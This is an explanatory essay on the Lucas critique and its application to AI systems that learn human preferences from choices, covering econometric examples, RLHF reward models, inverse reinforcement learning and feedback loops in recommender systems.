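# The Lucas critique and human preferences learned before AI changes the world

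## The Lucas critique in economics

The Lucas critique is the argument that patterns in past economic data can be a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people who learn of the policy adjust their behaviour to it. The American economist Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) against the statistical models that economists then used to compare tax, spending and monetary policies. Those models consisted of relations fitted to past data, such as the relation between households' income and their spending. People's past behaviour depended partly on the policies in force at the time, so even a relation that had held for twenty years could fail once a government acted on it.

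Policy here means the rule a government follows, so a policy change is a change to that rule. If a central bank always raises interest rates when inflation is up, raising them this month for that reason is not a change of policy.

The argument also seems to apply to artificial intelligence. Many AI systems learn what people want from records of what people clicked, chose or rated. Companies then deploy those systems on a scale that can change what people see, which options they have and which choices benefit them, but the records predate those changes. Some of what a system learned may reflect something lasting about people, and the rest may reflect the conditions in which they chose. Lucas's examples show how confusing the two leads to errors and how large those errors can get, and they include a proposal about what lasts.

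### Models with fixed behaviour

The large econometric models of the time differed in detail, but Lucas could write them all in one form:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, including output, prices and employment. Influences from outside the model, including those a government controls, are x(t), and ε(t) is a random shock. The parameters θ describe how people respond, for instance how much of an extra dollar of income households spend. Economists estimated θ from past data, fed in a hypothetical future path for taxes or the money supply, and calculated the resulting y(t). This only makes sense if θ stays the same whichever path they feed in.

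Lucas thought that "everything we know about dynamic economic theory" counted against this. The parameters in θ summarise decisions, and decisions depend on expectations. A household needs some view of its future income before it can decide what to spend, and a firm needs some view of future taxes before it buys a machine. To hold θ fixed while policy changes is to assume that people's expectations about policy do not respond to policy. Lucas proposed a pair of equations instead:

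x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

The new symbol λ describes the policy rule, and η(t) stands for random departures from it. A change in λ alters both the taxes or interest rates that people face and θ, which describes how people respond to them. The old models captured the first effect but left out the second.

Suppose that households spend a fixed share of the income they expect over the long run, which they estimate from their current and past income. After a rise in income, their spending rises gradually as they come to believe that the rise will last. An economist fits an equation to this pattern. The government then announces a permanent supplement to everyone's income. Households know it will last, so they immediately raise their spending by that share of the supplement. The equation predicts a smaller initial increase, because past rises in income were usually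 temporary. If the supplement is constant, the forecast eventually becomes accurate. Lucas showed that if the supplement grows every year, the forecast stays wrong and can settle either above or below actual spending.

Lucas agreed that forecasters' models had a good record, but he argued that this was no evidence about what would happen under a different policy rule. The models could predict next quarter's output well because policy kept following much the same rule and because forecasters kept re-estimating their equations.

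### Inflation and output

The best-known example concerns the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low and output high when inflation is high. The major econometric models of the time implied that this trade-off was permanent, so a government could permanently raise output by accepting higher inflation. Lucas built a small model that would produce the same data without a permanent trade-off.

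In Lucas's model, sellers work in many separate markets, and each seller sees the price in one market but not the general price level. If the price of a seller's good has risen relative to the prices of other goods, producing more is profitable. If all prices have risen together, the seller has no reason to produce more, because nothing has changed in real terms. The seller sees only that the price is higher than expected, and has to guess how much of the unexpected rise is relative to other prices.

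The sensible guess depends on what usually happens. Let τ² be the variance of relative prices, and σ² the variance of the general price level around the level people expected. On average, a fraction θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²) of any price surprise is a change in relative prices. (Lucas used θ for this fraction too, although in the general form it stands for all the behavioural parameters together.) Let β be the percentage by which sellers raise output for each 1% rise in what they take to be their relative price. Averaged over all markets, this gives

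output deviation = θβ × (actual inflation − expected inflation),

where the deviation is the percentage by which output exceeds its trend.

Lucas put no numbers into this equation, but round ones make the error easy to see. If β = 1 and τ² = σ² = 1, then θ is one half. Suppose also that inflation is usually 2% and people expect this. In a year when inflation is 3%, output is 0.5% above trend, and in a year when it is 1%, output is 0.5% below. An economist who plots the years on a graph finds a stable line with a slope of 0.5 and sees no sign of a problem in the data. Extended to 6% inflation, the line predicts a gain in output of 0.5 × (6 − 2), or 2%.

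Suppose the government takes the advice and aims for 6% every year. Once people expect 6%, the gain is 0.5 × (6 − 6), which is zero. The line has the same slope but has shifted, because its position depended on the 2% that people used to expect.

The slope can change as well. If the new policy is erratic, so that σ² rises from 1 to 3, then θ falls to 1/(3 + 1) and the slope halves to 0.25. Sellers who have learned that the general price level varies a lot respond less to any one price rise, so a surprise moves output half as much as before. In both cases, people's tastes are unchanged and β stays at 1.

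The economist could have predicted the change in slope only by knowing θ and β separately, but under the old policy the slope of the line is only their product. A slope of 0.5 fits both β = 1 with τ² = 1 and β = 0.625 with τ² = 4. When σ² rises to 3, the first pair gives a slope of 0.25 and the second a slope of about 0.36. More years of inflation and output data under the old policy would not help to choose between the pairs, but data from a second policy with a different σ² would, as would a direct measurement of how much relative prices vary.

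Lucas expected the parameter β to be "reasonably stable" over time and across economies at a similar level of development. β reflects technology, such as how easily producers can store goods, and tastes, such as how willing people are to work more this year and less the next. He also saw no reason for the variance of relative prices to change with the government's management of demand. He gave no test of β's stability here, and elsewhere in the paper he allowed that parameters can drift for reasons unrelated to policy, such as technological change. He was claiming only that the policies under discussion were unlikely to change β.

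### A temporary tax credit

Lucas also gave an example in which a policy accomplishes more than a fitted model predicts, the reverse of the error in the Phillips curve case. An investment tax credit lets a firm deduct part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated in 1967 how such tax measures affect investment, and Lucas regarded their work as conditional forecasting at its best. Their method treated each change in the credit as permanent. But a government that uses the credit against a recession wants firms to see it as temporary, so that they hurry to buy while it lasts.

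Suppose a credit saves a firm one dollar on a machine, the cost of capital is 14% a year and the machine depreciates by 15% a year. Lucas took both rates from Hall and Jorgenson. The dollar saved today is worth $1.14 next year. But if the credit is permanent, new machines will carry the same discount next year, which lowers the value of the remaining 85% of the old machine by 85 cents. The net inducement to buy is therefore only 29 cents.

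Now suppose the credit is off for five years on average, then on for one. A firm that buys while the credit is on expects it to be gone next year, so the machine keeps its value and the incentive is the full $1.14. In a year without the credit, there is a one in five chance that it will return next year and cut the value of anything bought now. This expected loss of 17 cents makes firms hold back. When the credit returns, the incentive therefore rises by $1.31, about 4.5 times the 29 cents calculated by treating the credit as permanent. In the extreme case, where the credit never lasts beyond a year but firms without it always expect it next year, the ratio is about 7.

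Lucas offered these figures as orders of magnitude. He thought the 4.5 figure would probably shrink somewhat in a model where firms adjust their equipment more gradually, but concluded that the true stimulus might still be several times the standard estimate. The calculation depends on firms knowing the pattern in which the credit is introduced and withdrawn. For a new measure with no known pattern, such as the original credit of 1962, he doubted that anyone could work out what firms had expected.

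### Structural models and their forerunners

The Phillips curve in the example is a reduced-form relation, a statistical relation fitted to observed behaviour without separating the causes that produce it. The parameter β is structural, meaning a quantity, such as a taste or a technology, that is assumed to stay fixed when policy changes. An economist who knows β and τ² can calculate in advance how the curve will shift under any policy, since the policy supplies the expected inflation and σ².

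Economists came to use the Lucas critique as the main defence of structural models, which derive people's behaviour from their tastes, expectations and constraints, and from the available technology. Lucas and Thomas Sargent criticised the older Keynesian models at a Federal Reserve conference in 1978, as the blog post *Lucas and Sargent on Optimization and Equilibrium in Macroeconomics* describes. *Economic World Model* (2026), a review of research on how economies change over time, also credits the critique with strengthening the case for structural models, and cites Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's 1982 work as an early example.

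Lucas acknowledged that the idea was older than his essay. He wrote that almost everything in it was already implicit in the work of Milton Friedman, John Muth and Frank Knight, and that the founders of econometrics had anticipated most of his criticisms. One of those founders, the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, explained the difference between "structural" and "confluent" relations in an exchange with the economist Jacob Marschak at a meeting in Oxford in 1936, according to Bjerkholt and Dupont-Kieffer. Two years later Frisch wrote a memorandum on Jan Tinbergen's statistical models of the business cycle, which Hendry and Morgan (1995) printed as *Autonomy of Economic Relations*. Frisch thought Tinbergen's work was perhaps the most important recent advance in the field, but objected that Tinbergen more or less took it for granted that curves fitted to data were the same relations that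 economic theory describes.

Trygve Haavelmo, who had worked at Frisch's institute in Oslo, turned the point into a definition. In *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, a chapter of a longer work on probability in econometrics, Haavelmo (1944) asked the reader to imagine testing a car on a flat, dry road. The tests would yield an accurate relation between the pressure on the accelerator and the car's top speed, which a driver could use to hold a given speed. But the relation would explain nothing about the engine, and it could break down as soon as any working part changed, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold. Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the degree that it survives changes elsewhere in the system. A confluent relation, derived by combining several others, can never be more autonomous than the relations it comes from.

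Haavelmo added two qualifications. First, a relation that isn't autonomous can persist for years if nothing happens to break it, so a long record of good fit is weak evidence of autonomy. Second, autonomy is relative, because a relation that looks basic may follow from a more basic one, and no purely mathematical test can identify the right level. Haavelmo called the search for autonomous relations an art. Lucas's β is open to the same doubt, since a taste for working now over working later presumably has its own causes.

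Marschak gave the clearest argument for wanting structural knowledge. *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (Heckman, 1999), a history of the subject, sets his 1953 argument beside Lucas's. Marschak asked how to predict the effect of a tax on a good that had never been taxed. Past prices and quantities contain no instance of the tax, but an economist can still predict its effect after estimating how buyers and sellers each respond to price. Suppose buyers want 100 − P units at price P and sellers offer P units. Without a tax, the price is 50 and 50 units are sold. With a 50% tax, buyers pay 1.5P when sellers receive P, so the market balances where 100 − 1.5P = P. Sellers then receive 40, buyers pay 60, and sales fall to 40 units. The prediction works because a buyer who faces a price of 60 has no reason to care how much of it is tax.

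Heckman stresses that this last step is an assumption. Besides knowing the structural parameters, the economist must connect the new policy to some variation that people have already experienced, as Marschak connected a tax to a price. If a government introduced random taxes into an economy that had never had them, and the uncertainty were unlike anything people had faced before, economists could not predict the response from past behavior. Heckman adds that structural knowledge is unnecessary if a government has tried the same policy before and economists can adjust for other changes in circumstances. The old reduced-form relation is then enough. That relation may also remain usable after a small departure from the usual policy. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites earlier work by Eric Leeper, Christopher Sims and Tao Zha, according to which people would take a long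 time to notice a sufficiently modest change.

So the critique applies most strongly to policies that are new, large and visible to the people they affect. It is an argument about how fitted relations could break down, and Heckman calls the evidence mixed at best on how often this has happened for the reason Lucas gave.

Machine learning researchers have recently restated the Lucas critique in their own terms. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) compares two kinds of program that learn to predict an economy. One learns how the economy responds separately from the government's rule, so a user can replace the rule. The other learns the combined result of the two. Both can predict well while the old rule lasts, but the second is biased under a new rule because it doesn't separate the old rule's effects from the rest of what it learned. If the model includes forward-looking people, a user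 who changes the rule must also solve again for their behavior.

### How AI systems learn from people

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a user, such as videos, songs, products or news stories, usually by learning from past behaviour. Some systems ask people what they like, but most rely heavily on what people do. They use the principle that choosing one option over another indicates a preference for it, which *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) traces to economics. The same paper notes that people can only choose among the options available to them. The clicks, ratings, choices and comments from which a system infers preferences are called feedback behaviour.

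One common method, matrix factorisation, starts from a table of ratings with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most of the cells are empty, because most users have never come across most items. The method gives each user and each item a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, it multiplies each number in the user's list by the matching number in the item's list and adds up the results. Training adjusts the lists until these sums are close to the ratings users gave. The system then fills in the empty cells the same way and recommends the items with the highest predicted ratings.

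Another method, the contextual bandit, learns while it recommends. It shows an item, records the response, updates its estimate of the user's numbers and picks the next item, sometimes mainly because the response will be informative. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that the standard versions of both methods assume that a user's preferences do not change over time. These versions treat the user's numbers much as the old econometric models treated θ, as fixed quantities that can be learned from more data.

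Large platforms keep learning after launch. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a platform that learns to estimate how much a user likes a category of content and uses a recommendation policy to set how much of it the user sees. When the platform temporarily boosts that content, users respond to videos they would rarely have seen otherwise. If the platform includes those responses in its next update, the feed can stay different after the boost ends.

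AI assistants, the conversational systems that companies build on large language models, learn from people differently. A language model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of writing, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. Developers then commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the responses people preferred. They then adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model stands in for the people at this stage and can score millions of responses that no person has read.

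The reward model summarizes certain judgements made at a certain time. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a critique of alignment methods that rely on a fixed statement of human values, describes the underlying data as "records of which output a person clicked in a specific context". According to *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), the recorded preferences reflect the responses the language model happened to produce for comparison, the circumstances of the people who compared them, and anything those people value in general. Assistants that adapt to individual users have a similar problem. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), they treat the preferences they have inferred so far as their target and make no allowance for change in the user or in society.

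This looks much like the situation Lucas described, and *XChoice* (2026) has already applied the critique to AI. It proposes judging a model by whether it weighs the considerations in a decision as people do, because a model can match people's choices in one setting for the wrong reasons. To apply the critique precisely, however, we have to specify what λ, θ and β correspond to when the learner is a recommender system or an AI assistant.

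The policy λ is the easiest to place, as it is the rule by which the system picks items or composes answers. Lucas let λ describe other disturbances besides government policy, so it can also cover the wider changes that AI brings, such as new products and new kinds of work. Unlike in the economic case, a recommender system computes its rule from its latest estimates of its users, whereas a finance ministry does not automatically rewrite the tax code when economists re-estimate the consumption function. A change in users' feedback behaviour therefore changes the recommender's rule, and the new rule may change their behaviour again.

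The natural counterpart of θ is the fitted relation between what a system presents and how people respond, which a recommender stores as predicted ratings and a reward model stores as scores. Tastes, meaning how much a person values an outcome apart from beliefs and available options, are the obvious candidate for β, the part that is supposed to stay fixed, because Lucas put them there. But he was thinking of people's willingness to shift work from one year to another, and he had little reason to expect a government's management of demand to change it. A system that chooses what someone reads every day, or answers their questions about how to live, could affect the tastes it is meant to measure much more directly. It is therefore an open question which of the things it has learned about people, if any, would stay fixed when its own rule changes.

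## What an AI learns when it learns preferences from choices

Developers usually turn people's comparisons into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, long before language models existed:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and the function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. (It is unrelated to the variance σ² in Lucas's model.) If A and B have equal scores, the chance that a person prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher, and to 88% if A scores 2 points higher. In training, developers adjust the reward model until its scores make the choices people actually made as likely as possible. If 73% of people prefer A to B, the fitted gap is about 1. The probabilities depend only on the gaps, so adding ten points to every score would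 not change them.

The number r reflects more than how much people value a response. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training AI with human feedback, lists many other influences on it, including the psychology and culture of the people who compare responses, the interface they use and the framing of the comparison.

### What goes into the score

The score combines tastes and beliefs. AI researchers commonly assume that people choose an option with probability proportional to e^(κU), where U is the option's expected utility and κ measures how reliably a person picks the better option. Expected utility is how much the person values each possible outcome, weighted by how likely they think it is. At κ = 0 people choose at random, and as κ grows they choose the best option more often. With two options, this rule reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula with r = κU. A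 high score can therefore reflect a strong taste for what a response offers or a confident belief that the response delivers it. A wide gap between two scores can also come from a weak preference that people express very consistently.

The learned scores also depend on which options people were offered. Both formulas imply that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on what else is available. Suppose people are evenly split between a short answer and a long one, so the two have equal scores. A developer then adds a second long answer, almost identical to the first. If people were deciding by length alone, they would still choose the short answer half the time and each long answer a quarter of the time. A model fitted to these choices would score the short answer about 0.7 points above either long one, although nobody's tastes have changed.

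Finally, choices reflect errors of judgement. The parameter κ allows for random mistakes, but Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people also depart from their own interests systematically. For example, they react to how a choice is framed and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. Some errors come from the survey itself. People may tend to pick whichever item comes first or last. If they favour the first, an interface that usually shows the longer response first would raise the fitted score for length. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) stress in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* that biases like this do not shrink as the sample grows.

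### An example with long answers

Suppose that readers care only about accuracy, and that each extra unit of accuracy adds v = 4 points to an answer's score. They can't check accuracy directly, so they take length as a sign of it. This is reasonable while long answers take effort to write, because people who don't know a subject rarely make that effort. Readers expect the longer of two answers to be 0.25 units more accurate, so its score is 4 × 0.25 = 1 point higher, and 73% of readers choose it.

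Machines then let anyone produce a long answer on any subject, and readers learn that length is no longer a sign of accuracy. They now expect the longer answer to be no more accurate than the shorter one, so the gap is 4 × 0 = 0 and 50% choose it. A reward model fitted to the old comparisons still predicts that 73% will. If readers have only partly adjusted and still think the longer answer is 0.1 units more accurate, the gap is 0.4 and about 60% choose it.

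The numbers are invented, but they line up closely with Lucas's inflation model. The value v plays the part of β, and the 0.25 plays the part of θ, the share of a price surprise that sellers put down to relative prices. The conditions that shape readers' guess are λ, here the way people and machines write answers. The fitted gap of 1 is the product of taste and belief, like the slope θβ of the Phillips curve. (In Lucas's general form, the gap itself would be part of θ.)

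The assistant can also cause the change that makes its reward model wrong. A developer who trains it against the old scores rewards length, and an assistant can add words far more easily than accuracy. The more words it adds, the less reason readers have to treat length as a sign of accuracy.

The old comparisons can't be used to work out v, because they contain only the product of v and the difference in accuracy that readers perceive. Readers with v = 4 who think the longer answer is 0.25 units more accurate produce a gap of 1, and so do readers with v = 2 who think it is 0.5 units more accurate. The two groups would behave differently if a website began to publish checked accuracy ratings. If two answers were equally long and their ratings differed by 0.5, readers with v = 4 would choose the more accurate one 88% of the time, and readers with v = 2 would choose it 73% of the time. A developer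 could run that comparison as an experiment, but could not work out the result from any number of old comparisons.

Readers may also have overestimated the accuracy of longer answers from the start. If longer answers were only 0.1 units more accurate, then 0.4 of the one-point gap came from a real gain in accuracy and the other 0.6 came from the overestimate. Someone who trains an assistant on the full point is training it partly on that overestimate.

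### Inferring rewards from behaviour

A structural economist would try to estimate v itself and then work out what readers will choose under the new conditions. A machine learning method called inverse reinforcement learning seems to do this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers specify a reward and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. Specifying the reward is easy for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but nobody knows how to write down a reward for cleaning a table properly. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that the behaviour would maximise. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

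The alternative is to copy the behaviour directly. If a commuter takes the same bridge to work every day, a system that imitates the commuter learns to take the bridge, which doesn't help when the bridge closes. A system that has inferred how the commuter weighs time against tolls and traffic can pick another route. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares this difference to the one between reduced-form and structural models in economics. It also describes a study that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off things like distance, traffic, hills and scenery. Route recommendations based on the result improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

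John Rust, one of the two authors, built an early economic version in 1987. He studied when to replace the engines of buses. An old engine costs more to run, while a replacement is expensive but resets the mileage to zero, so a sensible operator has to think ahead. The long-run value of taking action a in situation s is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ × (expected value of the situation that follows),

where r is the immediate payoff and δ, a number below 1, discounts the future. The operator also responds to things that the researcher doesn't observe. Under a standard assumption about how these vary, the probability of replacing an engine is σ(Q(s, replace) − Q(s, keep)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with long-run values in place of scores, and if δ is zero, so that the operator ignores the future, it becomes the original formula. Researchers estimate such a model by trying different payoffs,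 and the usual method solves the operator's planning problem again for each one, until the predicted choices match the recorded choices as well as possible.

Economists call such models dynamic discrete choice models. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that they are the same model as a leading form of inverse reinforcement learning. Economists attribute the apparent randomness in people's choices to influences that researchers can't observe, while the machine learning version gives the decision maker a bonus for varying its choices. Once the two are on the same scale, they imply identical choice probabilities, so no record of behaviour could favour one explanation over the other.

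Economists want to know the payoffs for the reason Marschak gave, to predict the effects of policies with no close precedent. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and past changes in the tax were too small to show what a large cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe a model that economists estimated under the high tax and then used to simulate lower taxes. In the simulations, combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol left most Danes better off, raised more revenue and reduced emissions.

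AI developers rarely attempt anything similar with ratings of assistants. Lambert finds inverse reinforcement learning "oddly absent" from RLHF practice, although the ideas are close. The usual reward model fits scores to comparisons and does not separate what raters want from what they believe. It is a reduced-form relation, although the word "reward" makes it sound structural.

### Different rewards that explain the same behaviour

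In inverse reinforcement learning, many different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. If every outcome is worth zero, for example, anything a person does is optimal. Ng and Russell already recognised this problem, and characterised all the rewards for which a given behaviour is optimal.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same constant to each doesn't change how outcomes rank. Researchers could resolve other ambiguities if they could watch the same person act optimally in enough different environments. For example, they would learn a good deal about the commuter's preferences by watching for a few weeks while the bridge was closed.

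But people don't always act optimally, which creates a deeper difficulty. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward combined with a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and limitations. An observer sees only the behaviour, and the paper shows that any reward could produce that behaviour if combined with the right planner. A person who eats an apple every day may like apples and plan well, or may hate apples and consistently fail to avoid them. More observation doesn't help, because the problem remains even if the observer can predict everything the person will do.

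Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the strange ones either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Reversing both takes only a few extra lines of code, so the explanation that the person hates apples and always fails to avoid them is about as simple as the explanation that the person likes them. Some explanations that nobody would accept are simpler still. One gives the person a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does, and a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. Under this explanation, nobody ever makes a mistake. A realistic explanation has to specify when people misjudge things and by how much, which takes a great deal of information.

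The proof is limited because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and because the claim that realistic accounts of people are complicated rests on informal argument. People infer preferences all the time and often agree with one another, so the result doesn't show that the task is hopeless. It does show that they must share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions don't come from observing behaviour alone. Developers are unlikely to build an assistant that assumes people hate whatever they choose. A more realistic case is the reader who picks the longer answer, who may enjoy detail or may have overestimated the answer's accuracy. A developer has to decide which before knowing whether to supply more detail.

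### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

A developer may not need to know the true reward. If all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same prediction about the change in question, it doesn't matter which is right. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, worked out when this happens. They assume that people maximise their payoffs, and that the researcher knows how much people discount the future and how the unobserved influences vary. Their results therefore address the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found, but not the problem of irrationality.

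A model might have a firm decide each year whether to be in a market where demand is high, medium or low. The firm may also have been in or out the year before, so there are six possible situations. Each has two options, which gives the model twelve payoffs. Records of the firm's behaviour supply only six independent probabilities, because the chance of being out is one minus the chance of being in. The researcher has to fill in the other six numbers by assumption, typically by setting some cost to zero.

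Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulated a firm whose true costs they knew, then estimated those costs under two common assumptions. One is that a firm gets nothing for its equipment when it leaves the market (zero scrap value). The other is that staying open costs nothing. The table gives the costs and the chance that a firm outside the market enters when demand is low.

| | True costs | Assuming no scrap value | Assuming no fixed running cost |
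|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Fixed running cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Chance of entry, no subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Chance of entry, subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Chance of entry, entry cost cut by 10% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

All three sets of costs explain the firm's past behaviour perfectly and give the same prediction for a subsidy of 0.9. The true entry cost is 9, so a 10% cut is the same policy, but the predictions for it range from a slight fall in entry to near-certain entry. They differ because choices depend on differences in value between options. The data reveal these differences, and a subsidy of a stated amount changes them by a known quantity. To work out 10% of a cost, however, the researcher needs to know the cost itself. In the set with no scrap value, the estimated entry cost is negative, so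 cutting it by 10% amounts to a tax.

Researchers therefore don't need to know the true payoffs to predict the effects of adding a fixed amount to one of them. The same is true of removing an option, provided that the remaining options lead to the same future situations as before. Researchers generally can't predict the effects of giving one group another group's payoffs, or of changing how today's choice affects tomorrow's situation. Nor can they predict the demand for a new option, unless its payoff is a known mixture of existing payoffs and its consequences are a similar mixture. Predicting how much better or worse off people will be is harder than predicting what they will do, but researchers can predict both when a payoff changes by a fixed amount.

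This problem arises even in Rust's study of bus engines. Rust used the model to predict how often the operator would replace engines if replacement cost more. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that if the cost rises by a percentage, the operator's observed behaviour alone doesn't determine the answer. Rust could give one because he assumed that the cost of replacing an engine doesn't depend on its mileage and set the cost of running a new engine to zero.

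The same paper has an example with real data on whether American landowners plant crops. An earlier model had set certain costs of leaving land uncropped to zero. Farmland sale prices gave separate evidence of the land's value, and they contradicted that assumption. The original and corrected models predicted the same long-run change in land use after a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted changes in opposite directions after a rise in the cost of replanting.

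Further assumptions can make some predictions possible. For example, a researcher who can measure part of the payoff directly, such as profits from sales, can predict the response to more volatile demand. This works only if the assumptions are right. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) warns that if the assumed form of the reward is wrong, both the estimated reward and the predictions drawn from it can be wrong. A more cautious approach is to report a range. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest and lowest outcomes consistent with the data and a few mild assumptions. It applies this method to an earlier finding that subsidising export revenue brings a better return than subsidising the cost of starting to export. The ranking held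 under weaker assumptions than the original study made, but it depended on scrap values being the same in all circumstances. Without that condition, subsidies for starting to export might bring the better return.

These results carry over fairly directly to recommender systems and assistants, though none of the papers is about them. When a platform removes a category of video, it removes an option, and past choices may be a good guide to what its users will watch instead. A format unlike anything users have seen is a new option, and past choices are a poor guide to how they will respond to it. When a recommender starts responding differently to clicks, it changes how today's choice affects tomorrow's feed. This makes no difference to what users click today if they never think about tomorrow's feed, but if they do, the effects generally can't be predicted from past clicks.

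When readers stop taking length as a sign of accuracy, the score of a longer answer falls by v times the change in their belief. The developer can't calculate this drop, even if it is a fixed amount, because they know neither v nor the change in belief. If part of the old gap in scores came from liking detail, that part would remain after the belief had gone, and the developer can't tell from the old comparisons how large it is.

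### Three questions about a change in behaviour

All these predictions also assume that people's tastes stay the same. Suppose the share of readers choosing the longer answer falls from 73% to 50%. At least three explanations would fit these figures exactly.

The readers' options or beliefs may have changed. In the original story, readers still value accuracy at 4 but no longer think that length is a sign of it. A change in the available answers could have the same effect, for example if the short ones got better.

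The change may be in how readers report their preferences. They may still prefer the longer answer by one point, but they know that their ratings train the assistant, and they worry that rewarding this long answer will make every answer long. If avoiding that is worth one point to them, the two considerations cancel and they split evenly between the longer and shorter answers. This is strategic feedback, which people choose partly for its effect on what the system will do later.

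Readers' tastes may have changed. Long answers may still seem 0.25 units more accurate, but readers may no longer care about accuracy, so v has dropped from 4 to 0. Perhaps months of chatting with an entertaining assistant have changed what they want from an answer. This is a preference shift, the only one of these changes in which Lucas's β itself changes.

The developer can distinguish between the explanations by collecting different data. It could let readers choose an answer for their own use and promise not to train on the choice. If only their reporting has changed, and they believe the promise, 73% should choose the longer answer again. It could also offer two answers of equal length with checked accuracy ratings 0.25 units apart, again without training on the result. Readers who still value accuracy at 4 will choose the more accurate answer 73% of the time, while readers who no longer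 care about accuracy will split evenly. Both tests need some assumption about readers' mistakes, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann give, and several things may have changed at once.

The answer affects what the developer should do. If beliefs changed, the old estimate of v is still good, and the developer needs to learn what readers now believe. If reporting changed, the ratings no longer directly record what readers want, and collecting more of them the same way won't fix that. If tastes changed, the developer can measure the new ones, but must also decide whether an assistant that helped change them should serve the new tastes or the old.

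## New choices and new information with tastes unchanged

Software can change what people choose without changing their tastes. It can change which options people see, what they believe about those options, or how much effort each choice takes. Suppose 73% of viewers would pick a documentary over a sitcom when both are one click away, a gap of 1 point on the Bradley–Terry scale. The platform then starts the sitcom automatically, so anyone who wants the documentary has to search for it. If the annoyance of searching cancels out that 1 point, viewers split evenly. They like documentaries as much as before, but their recorded choices now look like those of people who have no preference between the two.

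Because recommender systems retrain on such records, the effects of one recommendation become part of the evidence for the next.

### Logs that contain earlier recommendations

Suppose people like two films equally and click on each 50% of the times they see it. A platform arbitrarily shows film A on 900 visits and film B on 100, so its log contains 450 clicks on A and 50 on B. A system that learns from the number of clicks will treat A as nine times as popular and show it even more often. A will then get an even larger share of the clicks, which will seem to confirm that it is more popular. Dividing each film's clicks by the number of times it was shown gives 50% for both, but the platform can only do this if it recorded what it showed.

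*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated this loop in communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. Users knew most of each item's value to them in advance. In every round, each user picked the item whose known value, multiplied by n^(−0.8), was highest, where n was the item's position in the recommended list. The first item had a weight of 1 and the tenth about 0.16, so a user would choose the tenth over the first only if its known value was more than six times as high.

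In one version of the simulation, each recommender trained once. Users' choices became slightly more alike, then returned to the level of overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true values. In the other version, the recommenders retrained in each of 90 rounds on all the data so far. Similar users' choices then overlapped more than under the ideal recommender, except when the recommender ordered items at random. The overlap kept growing without a corresponding gain in value to users. The users who got the least value were generally those whose choices had converged most with their nearest neighbour's.

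This result depends partly on how researchers define similar users. Chaney and colleagues paired each user with whoever the recommender currently rated as most similar, so the pairs could change every time it retrained. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) compared this with pairs based on users' true tastes, which never change. With those pairs, not every recommender made users more alike than the ideal one did. But Chaney and colleagues had also tried pairing users at random, and those users' choices still overlapped more than under the ideal recommender, so the convergence across the whole community doesn't depend on how similar users are defined. Because simulated users follow whatever rules the researchers give them, the simulations make the loop plausible but can't establish how strong it is on a real platform.

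The same problem affects tests of recommenders. Researchers often hold back some choices from an old log and check whether a new system can predict them. If an old recommender influenced those choices, the test favours new systems that resemble it. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, a research website that recommends films and publishes its users' ratings. The site uses collaborative filtering, the family of methods that includes matrix factorisation, so other systems of this type will probably do well on its data. In preliminary simulations, giving some observations more weight to correct for past recommendations raised the value users got from their choices and reduced the overlap between different users' choices.

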